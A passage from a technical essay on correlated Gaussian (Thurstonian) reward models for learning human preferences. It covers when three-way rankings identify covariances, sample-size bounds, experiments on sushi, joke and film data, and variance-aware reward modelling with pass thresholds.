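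This holds because $j$ beats $k$ in exactly three of the six rankings: the two with $j$ on top and the ranking $i, j, k$.

With three answers, data on winners alone can't determine the model, because they supply two free probabilities for four parameters. Suppose each answer wins a third of the time. All three could be equally good, with independent utilities of equal variance, or A and B could have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, while C has a standard deviation of 3 and a mean 0.78 lower. Pairwise data separate these cases, because C beats each of the others only 40% of the time in the second.

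Full rankings of three items supply five free probabilities for the four parameters. To show that they determine all four, the proof draws each judgment as a point in a plane. Only differences in utility matter, so two coordinates are enough:

$$V_1 = \frac{X_A + X_B - 2X_C}{\sqrt{6}}, \qquad V_2 = \frac{X_A - X_B}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Three lines through the origin mark the ties A = B, B = C and A = C. They cut the plane into six sectors of 60 degrees, one for each ranking. Crossing a line swaps two adjacent items in the ranking. The judgments form a Gaussian cloud, usually elliptical and off-centre, and the probability of a ranking is the share of the cloud in its sector.

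We next stretch the plane until the cloud is round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The three lines still pass through the origin, but the angles between them change. These angles now contain all the information about the covariance, and the position of the cloud's centre contains the information about the means.

Each pairwise probability gives the distance from the centre to one line. If raters prefer A to B 76% of the time, the centre lies 0.71 standard deviations from the line A = B, on the side where A is better.

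The proof finds the angle between two lines from the share of the cloud in the wedge between them, on the far side from the centre. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that this share increases steadily with the angle. Widening the wedge adds area, and the centre also has to move towards the wedge to keep the same distances from both lines, which adds more probability. Only one angle can therefore match the observed share.

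Psychologists have long used an equivalent step. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005), in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, estimate tetrachoric correlations. A tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between two normal variables, estimated from data that record only whether each exceeds a threshold. Here the two variables could be $X_A - X_C$ and $X_B - X_C$, and a ranking records whether each is above zero. The chance that both are above zero rises with their correlation, so the share of rankings in which both are above zero determines the correlation.

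With equal means, the centre of the cloud sits where the lines cross, so a sector's share of the rankings is its angle divided by 360 degrees. In the guitar example with $\rho = 0.8$, the two rankings that put C in the middle have sectors of 26 degrees and each occur 7.2% of the time. The other four have sectors of 77 degrees and each occur 21.4% of the time.

### From angles to a covariance matrix

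Standard deviations of correlated variables combine like the sides of a triangle. Since $X_A - X_C$ is the sum of $X_A - X_B$ and $X_B - X_C$,

$$s_{AC}^2 = s_{AB}^2 + s_{BC}^2 + 2 r\, s_{AB}\, s_{BC},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two differences on the right. This is the cosine rule. We can therefore draw the items as the corners of a triangle, with the distance between two corners equal to the spread of that pair. The angle at each corner equals the angle of the sectors in which that item ranks second.

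Angles determine the shape of a triangle but not its size, and the size only sets the unit of utility. The guitar example has angles of 77 degrees at A and B and 26 degrees at C. The sides from C are therefore 2.24 times as long as the side between A and B, so the utility difference between either practice plan and the tips varies 2.24 times as much as the difference between the two plans.

The means follow from the ratios already found from the pairs, since $\mu_A - \mu_B = z_{AB}\, s_{AB}$. With three items, the fifth free probability can then be used to check the Gaussian assumption. For example, if raters split 50-50 between A and B and between B and C, then under any Gaussian model they must also split 50-50 between A and C.

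For more than three items, the proof joins triangles that share a side. Each triangle has its own arbitrary unit, but the shared pair must have the same spread in both. Suppose a fourth answer, D, is another practice plan with the same mean, and rankings of A, B and D put each of them second equally often. Triangle ABD is then equilateral, so if we set the spread of A and B to 1, the spread of A and D is also 1. Triangle ABC gives 2.24 for A and C. Rankings of A, C and D then determine the shape of triangle ACD and therefore the spread of C and D.

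Continuing in this way gives every $s_{ij}$ in the same unit. Because the rows of the normalised matrix sum to zero, its entries are

$$\sigma_{ii} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_{ij}^2 - \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{j,k} s_{jk}^2, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \frac{\sigma_{ii} + \sigma_{jj} - s_{ij}^2}{2}.$$

Each item's mean is the average of its differences from all the items, including the zero difference from itself. A final rescaling makes the variances add up to $n$.

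Raters never have to order more than three items at a time, because in a Gaussian model of 50 answers, the probabilities of three-way rankings determine how often each order of all 50 would occur. This depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption, under which the spreads of the utility differences between pairs describe all the dependence between items. If the population has several distinct camps, rankings of larger sets could contain information that three-way rankings don't.

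### Different covariances, the same rankings

In an earlier example, three independent items had equal means, and the one with a standard deviation of 3 came first 42.8% of the time. This is the same figure as for C in the guitar example with $\rho = 0.8$, and the agreement is exact. The two covariance matrices, with the items in the order A, B, C, are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0\\ 0.8 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 9\end{pmatrix}.$$

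The two matrices give the same probability to every ranking of the three answers, so a developer cannot tell which is correct from rankings of these answers, however many they collect. In the first matrix, people who like one practice plan tend to like the other. In the second, opinions of the two plans are unrelated, and opinions of C vary widely.

Tsai (2003), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment*, analyses such sets of indistinguishable models, known as equivalence classes. As Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt report the rule, two covariance matrices are equivalent if we can turn one into the other by

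$$\sigma'_{ij} = c\,\sigma_{ij} + d_i + d_j,$$

where $c$ is positive, the $d_i$ are any numbers that leave a valid covariance matrix, and the means change by a factor of $\sqrt{c}$. Taking $c = 5$ and $d = (-2, -2, 2)$ turns the first matrix above into the second. The rule multiplies every squared spread by $c$, so the ratios between spreads never change.

The theorem of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues is consistent with this, because their normalisation picks one matrix from each class. Rankings determine only the class. All the matrices in a class make the same predictions, so knowing the class is enough to predict every choice, including the 86% in the opening table, but not to tell whether people who like A tend to like B.

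Even independence is hard to test with three items. *Estimability in the Multinomial Probit Model* (Bunch, 1991) gives an example in which independent utilities would need variances of 1.9, 1.6 and −0.4 to produce the covariance matrix of the utility differences. A variance can't be negative, so the utilities can't be independent. The third item is a compromise, because people who prefer the first item to it also tend to prefer it to the second. If the three means were equal, the compromise would come first 20% of the time, whereas independent utilities with equal means give each item at least a 25% chance.

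Four items allow a stronger test. If their utilities are independent, the squared spreads must satisfy

$$s_{AB}^2 + s_{CD}^2 = s_{AC}^2 + s_{BD}^2 = s_{AD}^2 + s_{BC}^2,$$

because each sum contains all four variances once. Suppose the fourth answer is a joke that has nothing to do with the rest, with unit variance, and A and B have correlation 0.8 as before. The sums are then 2.4, 4 and 4, so a love-or-hate C can no longer explain the rankings. A developer could reject independence, although the correlation itself would remain unidentified.

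A good fit from a model with independent utilities also doesn't establish that the utilities are independent. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt asked 57 Spanish psychology students to rank four career areas and found that the equal-variance Thurstone model fitted well. They then used Tsai's rule to construct an equivalent covariance matrix in which all the utilities are correlated, with correlations from −0.25 to 0.36. The students' rankings are equally probable under the independent and correlated models.

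Assuming equal variances narrows the class to one free number, $c$. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, show that changing this number turns each correlation $\rho$ into $c\rho + 1 - c$. With $c = 0.5$, correlations of 0.8 and 0 become 0.9 and 0.5. Their order stays the same, so a researcher could say that A is more strongly correlated with B than with C. But that conclusion depends on the assumed variances as well as the rankings. The love-or-hate matrix shows what happens without the assumption.

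### What earlier work had established

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues write that before their work "even *identifiability* results" did not exist for correlated Gaussian utilities. This claim is too broad, because econometricians and psychologists had answered related questions, though for different kinds of data and often without proving the three-way case.

In econometrics, Bunch counted the parameters that a modeller has to fix by convention when people choose among $J$ options. There are $J+2$ if each option has a free mean, which leaves as many free parameters as the count above. With two options, no covariance parameter remains free. Bunch cites a 1982 study of travel choices that wrongly assumed one did.

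Having the permitted number of parameters does not guarantee that they are identifiable. One of Bunch's examples has three parameters before scaling, which is the permitted number: a variance shared by two options, the covariance between them, and the third option's variance. These parameters are not identifiable, and the two matrices above both belong to this family. An influential 1979 book on the model used this specification, and a later simulation study adopted it, before B. R. Dansie pointed out the error in 1985.

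Bunch also compared two analyses of how commuters in Washington, D.C. chose between driving alone, sharing a ride and taking the bus. One team assumed independent noise with unequal variances, while the other allowed correlations. After converting both results to the same conventions, Bunch found no striking differences between them, so the apparent disagreement about correlation was largely a difference in notation.

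Bunch's method treats the covariance matrix of the utility differences as observable and checks whether a chosen specification matches it one to one. The three-way theorem settles whether choices from small sets reveal that matrix.

Psychologists came closer to the theorem. *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models* (Tsai, 2000) introduced equivalence classes for ranking data and fully characterised those of the equal-variance and unequal-variance Thurstone models. The 2003 paper extended the analysis to raters who each judge many pairs. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt describe the resulting rule as giving the full set of equivalent models and conclude that the relative squared spreads are unique. If the rule does give every equivalent model, it is an identifiability result. For rankings of three items, it appears to be equivalent to the three-item theorem.

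*Learning Correlated Reward Models* cites Bunch but neither Tsai nor Maydeu-Olivares. Two of its results go beyond this earlier work. The impossibility theorem applies to every mean vector and covariance matrix when the data consist of separate pairwise probabilities. The joining argument shows that anonymous rankings of three items are enough for any number of items, whereas the psychological models use data from people who each rank the whole set or judge every pair.

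### Several pairs from one rater

The impossibility theorem assumes that the analyst knows only how often each item beats each other item. A dataset that also records who made each comparison can contain more information. Suppose each rater in the guitar example compares A with C and then B with C, and has the same utilities both times. If the utilities of the two plans are independent, 33.3% of raters choose both plans over the tips. If they have a correlation of 0.8, 42.8% do. These are also the percentages of rankings that put C last.

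Deleting the column of rater identities destroys this information. The analyst then sees only two 50-50 splits and can't tell whether the people who chose A over C also chose B over C. For three items, two comparisons per rater are enough in principle, provided that different raters answer different combinations of pairs and each rater's utilities stay the same between questions. The joint results then give the three angles of the triangle.

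Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt demonstrate this with data from 294 Spanish students, who chose the car they preferred in each of the 21 pairs from a set of seven compact cars. A model with a free covariance matrix fitted the choices well, and a model with independent utilities and unequal variances clearly did not. If the researchers had recorded only the 21 percentages, one for each pair, they would have had too little information to estimate the covariance.

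Their estimates also show why spreads are safer to interpret than covariances. The squared spreads from the Citroën AX are 2.02 for the Nissan Micra and 2.00 for the Volkswagen Polo, so in the model the two cars are almost equally similar to the Citroën. The covariances alone might suggest that the Nissan is more similar, because its estimated covariance with the Citroën is 0.29, while the Volkswagen's is set to zero by convention. But the Nissan also has a larger variance, which offsets its larger covariance. The squared spread from the Citroën is 1.46 for the Peugeot 106 and 2.99 for the Seat Ibiza, so the variance of the students' utility difference was about twice as large between the Citroën and the Seat as between the Citroën and the Peugeot.

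People who answer many pairs can contradict themselves, for instance by choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. This can't happen in a ranking, or in Thurstone's model if each rater has one fixed set of utilities. With seven cars there are about 2.1 million possible patterns of answers to the 21 questions, and only 5,040 of them correspond to a ranking. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández credit Yoshio Takane with adding an independent random error to each comparison in 1987, which lets the model allow for contradictions. In the car study, the estimated variance of this error is 0.29. For the Citroën and the Volkswagen, that is about 13% of the variance of the comparison, and the rest comes from stable differences between students.

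Repeated pairs have an advantage over a single ranking because they separate stable from momentary variation. Suppose a rater happens to be patient today and therefore likes both practice plans more than usual. In a three-way ranking, this appears as correlation between the plans, even if the same person would prefer the tips tomorrow. Comparisons on different days would count only the part of the preference that lasts, which is usually the part of interest when inferring what people value. However, the method assumes that errors on different pairs are unrelated, and raters who remember their earlier answers may repeat them to be consistent. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt recommend randomising the order of the pairs, which limits this carry-over but does not remove it.

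Rankings like those collected for InstructGPT contain evidence about correlation, but standard reward-model training discards it by splitting the rankings into pairs and adding up the Bradley-Terry losses. If each response appears in only one comparison, the data contain no such evidence, and keeping rater identities would not help because no rater has compared the same response with two others.

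## Estimating correlated utilities: sample sizes and results on real preferences

With unlimited data, three-way rankings reveal how the utilities of different items vary together. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also worked out how many rankings are enough, a number that grows with the square of the number of items. They tested whether a model with correlations predicts real preferences about sushi, jokes and films better than Bradley-Terry, which has none. The correlated model had a higher median accuracy in only one of 16 tests.

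### How the number of rankings grows

Suppose a developer wants to estimate every mean and every entry of the covariance matrix to within $\varepsilon$, in units where the average variance of the $n$ items is 1. The upper bound assumes that each of the six orders of any three items has a probability of at least $\gamma$. If the developer can choose which triples people rank, a polynomial-time algorithm succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

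$$N = C\,\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2\,\gamma^{24}}\,\log\frac{n}{\delta}\,\log^6\frac{n}{\gamma\varepsilon}$$

rankings, where $C$ is an unspecified constant. The lower bound is of order $(n^2/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$, so the two agree on $n$ and $\varepsilon$ up to logarithms.

The $n^2$ comes from the number of pairs. If A and B never appear in the same triple, no ranking depends on the correlation between their utilities. A ranking of A, C and D depends only on the joint distribution of those three utilities, which is the same whether people who like A tend to like B or hate it. Every pair must therefore appear together in a triple often enough to estimate its covariance.

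To find how often each pair must appear together in the rankings, the proof compares two models with zero means. The utilities are independent in one model, while in the other the utilities of items A and B have covariance $\varepsilon$. A ranking that includes both items contributes at most $\varepsilon^2$ to the KL divergence between the models, and any other ranking contributes nothing. If some pair appears together in fewer than $\log(1/\delta)/(4\varepsilon^2)$ rankings, then under one of the two models the estimate of some entry of the covariance matrix is off by at least $\varepsilon/4$ with probability at least $\delta$.

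With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the threshold is 300 rankings per pair. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs and each ranking covers three of them, so the developer needs at least 500,000 rankings. The number actually needed is probably much higher. Suppose the two practice plans in the guitar example are uncorrelated and the developer knows everything except this correlation. Estimating it to within 0.1 with 95% probability would still take about 2,500 rankings of the three answers. Estimating it to within 0.0125, the error in the lower bound, would take about 160,000.

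### Reading the upper bound

The probabilities of the six orders of three items add up to 1, so $\gamma$ cannot exceed 1/6. The factor $\gamma^{-24}$ is therefore at least $6^{24}$, or about $5 \times 10^{18}$, even when all the items are equally good. For three independent items one step apart, the least likely order has a probability of 1.6%, which raises the factor to about $10^{43}$.

These bounds are too loose to use as sample sizes. For a single triple, the corresponding theorem has $\gamma^{-20}$ in place of $\gamma^{-24}$, so an accuracy of 0.1 would take at least $4 \times 10^{17}$ rankings before constants and logarithms, whereas the direct calculation for the guitar example gave 2,500.

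The exponent is large because the proof multiplies the worst-case error growth of several steps. An error in the observed shares can grow by a factor of $1/\gamma^4$ when the algorithm converts shares into angles, by $1/\gamma^6$ when it converts angles into a covariance matrix for three items, and by $1/\gamma^2$ when it combines the triples. The product is $1/\gamma^{12}$, and the number of rankings grows with its square, $1/\gamma^{24}$. The proof also appears to drop a factor of $1/\gamma$ in the first step, which would make the exponent 26.

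Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the estimator near-optimal, which is correct for its dependence on $n$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. But the lower bound does not contain $\gamma$, so it remains unknown how many extra rankings are needed when some orders are rare. This matters because near-copies, the main reason to model correlation, produce rare orders. With a correlation of 0.8 between the practice plans, the tips land between them in only 14% of rankings. As the correlation approaches 1, that share falls to zero and the upper bound goes to infinity.

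### The algorithm behind the bound

The proof of identifiability used every triple of items, and 100 items have 161,700 triples. For $n$ items, the algorithm needs fewer than $n^2$ triples, and at most 9,800 when $n = 100$.

1. For each item, arrange all the other items in a binary tree. People rank the item together with each pair of neighbours in its tree.
2. For each triple, convert the shares of the six orders into angles and then into ratios between the spreads of the three pairs.
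3. Find the matrix whose ratios of squared spreads come closest to these estimates, by minimising the largest relative discrepancy.
4. Use the fitted spreads to put the means from different triples in the same unit, and find the set of means that fits them best.

To compare the spread of two distant pairs, the algorithm goes through a chain of triples, each sharing a pair with the next, and every link adds some error. The trees limit this error by keeping each chain to at most about 30 links for 100 items. A practical weakness is that step 3, as written, does not require the result to be a valid covariance matrix, so a small sample could produce a matrix that no set of utilities could have.

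### Predicting two items from four

The experiments use maximum likelihood instead of this algorithm. Each test takes six items that one person has ranked or rated. The model predicts the person's order of two items from their order of the other four.

The Gaussian model makes a prediction by drawing many sets of six utilities from its fitted distribution and keeping only the sets that put the four known items in the observed order. It then checks which of the other two items is higher more often in those sets. If all orders are equally likely, it keeps one draw in 24. With ten known items it would keep one in 3.6 million, so a system with a longer record of a user's choices would need a more efficient method.

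Bradley-Terry treats utilities as independent, so it cannot use the four known items and predicts the same winner for everyone. The tests also include matrix completion, a method from recommender systems that learns a list of numbers for each person and each item and combines them to predict ratings.

The first tests used simulated people, whose true means and covariances the team knew. The table gives the median accuracy.

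| Means | Covariance | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian, pairs | Gaussian, best-of-three | Matrix completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Independent, equal variance | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Zero | Every entry +1 or −1 | 50% | 50% | 79% | 78% |
| Zero | Random | 50% | 51% | 67% | 67% |
| Random | Independent, equal variance | 70% | 66% | 70% | 70% |
| Random | Every entry +1 or −1 | 79% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
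| Random | Random | 63% | 68% | 71% | 71% |

The second row is the clearest success for best-of-three data. A covariance matrix containing only +1 and −1 divides the items into two groups, and anyone who likes one group dislikes the other. With eight items in two equal groups, the two hidden items come from different groups in 4/7 of cases. A perfect model gets all of those cases right and half of the rest, or 79% overall, so the best-of-three model could not have done better. Taken literally, this matrix has $\gamma = 0$, because an item never falls between two items from the other group, so the upper bound gives no guarantee here.

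When the means differ, pairs are useful even though the impossibility theorem rules out recovering the exact covariance matrix from them. They match best-of-three data in the fifth row and achieve more than half of the gain over Bradley-Terry in the last row. This is because lopsided pairs still give some information about the covariance. Two items in the same group of the fifth row differ only in their means, so the better one always wins, which suggests that their utilities are positively correlated.

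In the fourth row, the Gaussian model trained on pairs did worse than Bradley-Terry because it fitted correlations that did not exist. When the utilities were correlated, the fitted correlations could depend on the random starting point of training.

### Sushi, jokes and films

The real datasets come from earlier research on recommendations. Only the sushi data originally contained rankings. The joke and film rankings come from ratings, with ties broken at random. Everyone in the Sushi A dataset ranked every item, while people in the other datasets ranked or rated only some items.

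| Dataset | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian, pairs | Gaussian, best-of-three | Matrix completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi A | 66% | 65% | 68% | 67% |
| Sushi B | 67% | 66% | 67% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| MovieLens, films with over 10,000 ratings | 61% | 59% | 61% | 60% |
| Netflix, films with over 100,000 ratings | 62% | 59% | 62% | 61% |

The best-of-three model beat the Gaussian model trained on pairs in all 16 combinations of dataset and input, by 1 to 5 points. Its median accuracy matched Bradley-Terry's in 14 of them, was 2 points higher on Sushi A, and was 1 point lower on one version of MovieLens. The difference between the two Gaussian models mostly shows that a developer who has only pairs should not fit a free covariance matrix to them.

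Cherapanamjeri and colleagues describe the gain over Bradley-Terry as modest and attribute this to strong differences in mean utility. If most people prefer film A to film B, knowing someone's taste adds little to the prediction. Randomly ordering tied items also limits every method's accuracy. If 30% of the hidden pairs had equal ratings, even a perfect model would score only 85%.

A second set of runs used only three items from each person in the training data, which is closer to how developers collect feedback. Matrix completion fell from 67% to 53% on Sushi A because it could no longer learn individual tastes. The best-of-three model did better, at 62%, but Bradley-Terry scored 64%. Bradley-Terry also scored 2 points higher than the best-of-three model on both versions of Sushi B, and the two were within a point of each other on jokes and films.

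Many of the fitted correlations make sense. On Netflix, the correlation is 0.56 between the first two *Spider-Man* films and −0.41 between *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor*. On MovieLens, some are harder to explain as taste, such as 0.61 between *GoldenEye* and *Father of the Bride Part II*. Both came out in 1995, so the correlation may partly reflect who was rating films at the time. Plausible correlations did not improve predictions on either dataset.

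### A menu with two items

Correlation matters more for choosing a set of items. Suppose a restaurant can offer only two kinds of sushi and each customer takes the one they prefer. The best menu maximises the average utility of the better item, which under the Gaussian model is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_i, X_j)] = \mu_i\,\Phi(\alpha) + \mu_j\,\Phi(-\alpha) + s_{ij}\,\phi(\alpha), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{s_{ij}},$$

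where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. A large spread $s_{ij}$ raises the average, because people who dislike one item are then more likely to enjoy the other. The formula uses only means and spreads, which three-way rankings determine up to the usual conventions, so models that predict the same rankings also recommend the same menu.

Suppose toro (fatty tuna) has a mean utility of 1, maguro (tuna) 0.8 and uni (sea urchin) 0.5. The utilities of the two kinds of tuna each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Uni's utility has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.3 with toro's. If each customer chooses their favorite item on the menu, a menu of toro alone gives an average utility of 1. Adding maguro raises this to 1.16, but adding uni instead raises it to 1.76, although uni has the lowest mean.

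The models fitted to the Sushi A data disagreed in the same way. All chose toro for a menu of one. For a menu of two, Bradley-Terry chose toro and maguro, because it always picks the items with the highest utilities. The best-of-three model chose uni and maguro, because its estimates for uni had high variance and a negative correlation with both kinds of tuna. The description of this menu translates maguro as "fatty tuna", the term used elsewhere for toro, so the menu's second item may be toro. The Gaussian model trained on pairs chose anago (eel) and toro.

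In the test data, the best-of-three model's two- and three-item menus included more people's favourite sushi than the other models' menus did. This is a weaker test than it may seem, because the share of people who find their favourite on a menu is the sum of the items' first-place shares, which the restaurant could count directly when everyone has ranked every item. The model would be more useful if each customer had ranked only three items. Maximising average utility also gives more weight to people with strong feelings about uni, and the evidence for the strength of those feelings depends on the Gaussian assumption.

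### Offering people several answers

An assistant that shows a user two answers faces the same choice as the restaurant. In the guitar example, all three answers have the same mean utility. If the user picks the better of the two shown, adding the second practice plan to the first raises expected utility by 0.25, while adding the short list of tips raises it by 0.56. A system that shows the two answers with the highest reward scores doesn't account for this difference and may show two versions of the same answer.

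Drawing several responses from a language model often produces such sets. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation in the values they preferred in a response. They also sampled responses to the same everyday prompts from 21 language models. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses from one model included a response that expressed traditional values. When the team asked a model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

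Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods could not learn preferences for traditional values from the usual sets of similar responses, but did much better with the diverse sets. Diverse sets should also help in estimating correlations, because rankings of three near-copies cannot show how people's opinions of one kind of answer relate to their opinions of another.

### From fixed menus to open-ended text

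None of the experiments by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues uses human rankings of language model outputs. A dataset of 100,000 outputs has about 5 billion pairs, so nobody could collect rankings that cover every pair. Covariances, like mean utilities, therefore have to be estimated from features that outputs share.

Several recent methods designed to personalise rewards also have a suitable structure. *LoRe* (2025) learns a small set of reward functions that all users share, and a list of weights $w_u$ for each user. User $u$'s reward for response $y$ is $b(y)^\top w_u$, where $b(y)$ contains the response's scores on these functions. For a new user, LoRe only has to learn the weights, which takes a handful of comparisons. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses the same kind of weighted sum, and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*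 (2026) builds on it to separate what users have in common from where they differ.

A correlated Gaussian model follows if the weights vary across users with a normal distribution and covariance matrix $\Omega$. The covariance between two responses is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_y, X_{y'}) = b(y)^\top\,\Omega\,b(y').$$

With ten shared reward functions, $\Omega$ has 55 distinct entries regardless of the number of responses, and the formula applies even to responses nobody has judged. The three methods learn from pairwise comparisons and rely on knowing which user made each one.

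Features can also make anonymous pairs more informative. Suppose raters differ only in how much they like brevity, with weights that have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. As the difference in length between two answers grows, the share of raters who choose the shorter one levels off at 84%, because the other 16% prefer longer answers. If everyone had the same weight, the share would approach 100%. The impossibility theorem does not apply because it treats each item's utility as a separate unknown. But inferring the variation between raters from where the share levels off assumes that utility is linear in length. If everyone stopped caring about length beyond some point, the share would level off too.

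Even with few features, different weights can predict the same choices, as in the earlier example of accuracy and brevity. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) gives another example, with two buyers and two cars. One set of weights implies that richer people prefer cheaper cars, and another set that fits equally well implies the opposite.

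One version of the film experiments comes closest to a test on text. Instead of giving each film its own parameters, the team computed them from a language model's embedding (a list of numbers representing text) of the film's database entry. This approach could extend to films that nobody has rated. In all six of these tests, the best-of-three model had the same median accuracy as Bradley-Terry, and its accuracy was up to 4 points lower than with separate parameters for each film.

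According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues argue that pairwise comparisons can be insufficient for direct preference optimization when groups with different preferences are mixed, and that feedback on three responses can help to separate the groups. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that disagreement may also come from forced choices, which hide that some people have no clear preference. A three-way ranking without ties would have the same problem.

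Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues' dataset, provides some of the necessary data. People choose the best of four responses, and at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets. But the choices from one set supply only three free probabilities, too few to identify the eight parameters of a correlated model of four responses. With ten judgments, an estimated share of 25% also has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Estimating correlations from these data would require combining many prompts through shared features.

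The alternative to three-way rankings is several comparisons from the same person, which can be hard to get. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a set of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users of a public site for comparing language models, an average of fewer than three votes per user. A three-way ranking needs only one sitting, but the person must read three responses instead of two, so it probably takes 1.5 to 3 times as long as a pairwise comparison, depending on whether reading or deciding takes longer. The lawyers in JudgmentBench took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, so they would need roughly 3 to 6 minutes per ranking. At that rate, even the lower bound of 500,000 rankings for 100 responses would take over 23,000 hours.

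## Reward models that give each response a mean and a variance

Suppose people compare three wedding toasts. A and B are conventional, and C is a roast that some raters love and others hate. The utilities are independent with mean 0, and their standard deviations are 1 for A and B and 3 for C. Raters split 50-50 on every pair, whether or not it includes the roast.

The difference appears when A and C are each compared with a better toast, D, which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A beats D 7.9% of the time, while C beats D 26.4% of the time. Bradley-Terry gives each toast a single number, so it can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two toasts. Fitted only to these two shares, it would place D 2.5 above A but only 1.0 above C, although A and C have the same mean. If it also had to fit the 50-50 split between A and C, it would give them the same utility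 and get both shares against D wrong.

The unequal-variance Thurstone model can represent all four toasts, and a network can compute its parameters from text. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han, Zhang and Zhou train a language model with two output layers, one for the mean $r$ of a response's utility and one for the variance $s^2$.

### What comparisons leave open

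In this notation, Thurstone's formula for the probability that raters prefer response 1 to response 2 is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right).$$

If a share $c$ of the annotators chose response 1, the loss for that pair is $-c\log p - (1-c)\log(1-p)$. Using the share instead of the majority's choice preserves information about how much the annotators disagreed.

The paper proves that adding a constant to all the means, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves every $p$ the same. These changes again amount to choosing a zero point and a unit, which a developer can fix by convention.

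Other ambiguities are harder to remove. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, for a similar model with Gumbel noise, that the multiplier can differ for every prompt. The same is true here if raters compare only responses to the same prompt. For example, tripling the means and standard deviations of all the toasts, but not the tax answers, changes no probability. Comparisons therefore can't show whether opinions vary more about toasts or about tax answers.

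The $n$ responses to a prompt have $n$ means and $n$ variances. Fixing the zero point and the unit leaves $2n-2$ free parameters, and the data give $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities. Two responses give one probability for two parameters, and three responses give three probabilities for four parameters. The numbers are equal at four responses, and there are more probabilities than parameters only with five or more.

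If responses have equal means, as A, B and C do, pairwise comparisons give no information about their variances, however many responses are compared. If the means are nearly equal, estimating the variances takes many comparisons. For example, a developer who already knows the gap between two means needs about 230 comparisons to estimate the standard deviation of the utility difference with a standard error of 10%, if the gap equals that standard deviation. If the gap is a tenth as large, the developer needs about 16,000.

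A network has fewer unknowns because it computes all the means and variances from shared features, but its variances can still be poorly determined. In the paper's experiments, the means and standard deviations from the plain Gaussian model were strongly correlated across responses, which the paper attributes to non-identifiability. The paper proves that the model is invariant to shifting and rescaling, but neither changes a correlation, so these invariances cannot be the cause. The correlation could instead come from prompt-specific multipliers or from variances that the data barely constrain.

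### Two thresholds

The proposed remedy is to ask two yes-or-no questions about each response separately: does it pass a low threshold $\tau_1$, and does it pass a high threshold $\tau_2$? Under the Gaussian model, the chance of passing threshold $k$ is

$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - \tau_k}{s}\right).$$

Let $z_k$ be the normal deviate that $\Phi$ maps to $q_k$. Then $r - \tau_1 = s z_1$ and $r - \tau_2 = s z_2$, which are two linear equations in two unknowns. Subtracting one from the other gives

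$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

With thresholds at −1 and 1, the toasts come out as follows.

| Toast | Pass the low threshold | Pass the high threshold | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1% | 15.9% | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0.33 | −0.33 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 99.9% | 84.1% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

One threshold would not be enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation. A pass rate of 84.1% at the low threshold fits a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but also a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 3.

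Because the thresholds are the same for every prompt, they also fix the constant and the multiplier for each prompt. In the guitar example, rankings could not distinguish a correlation between the two practice plans from independent plans and a love-or-hate list of tips, but pass rates can. All three answers would have the same pass rates in the first case, while in the second the list of tips would have the rates of toast C.

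The equations use pass rates, which have to be estimated from many raters because each person answers only yes or no. With 100 raters per toast, the standard error of $s$ would be about 0.1 for A and 0.5 for C. The thresholds also need to be well placed. If they are too close together, the second answer adds little information, and if they are extreme, almost every response passes or fails.

Human raters would bring back a problem that rankings avoid, because people differ in how good a response must be before they call it "good" rather than "acceptable". If these personal thresholds vary with standard deviation $t$, the equations give $\sqrt{s^2 + t^2}$ instead of $s$. For toast A and $t = 1$, that would be 1.41 instead of 1.

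### How fast the estimates converge

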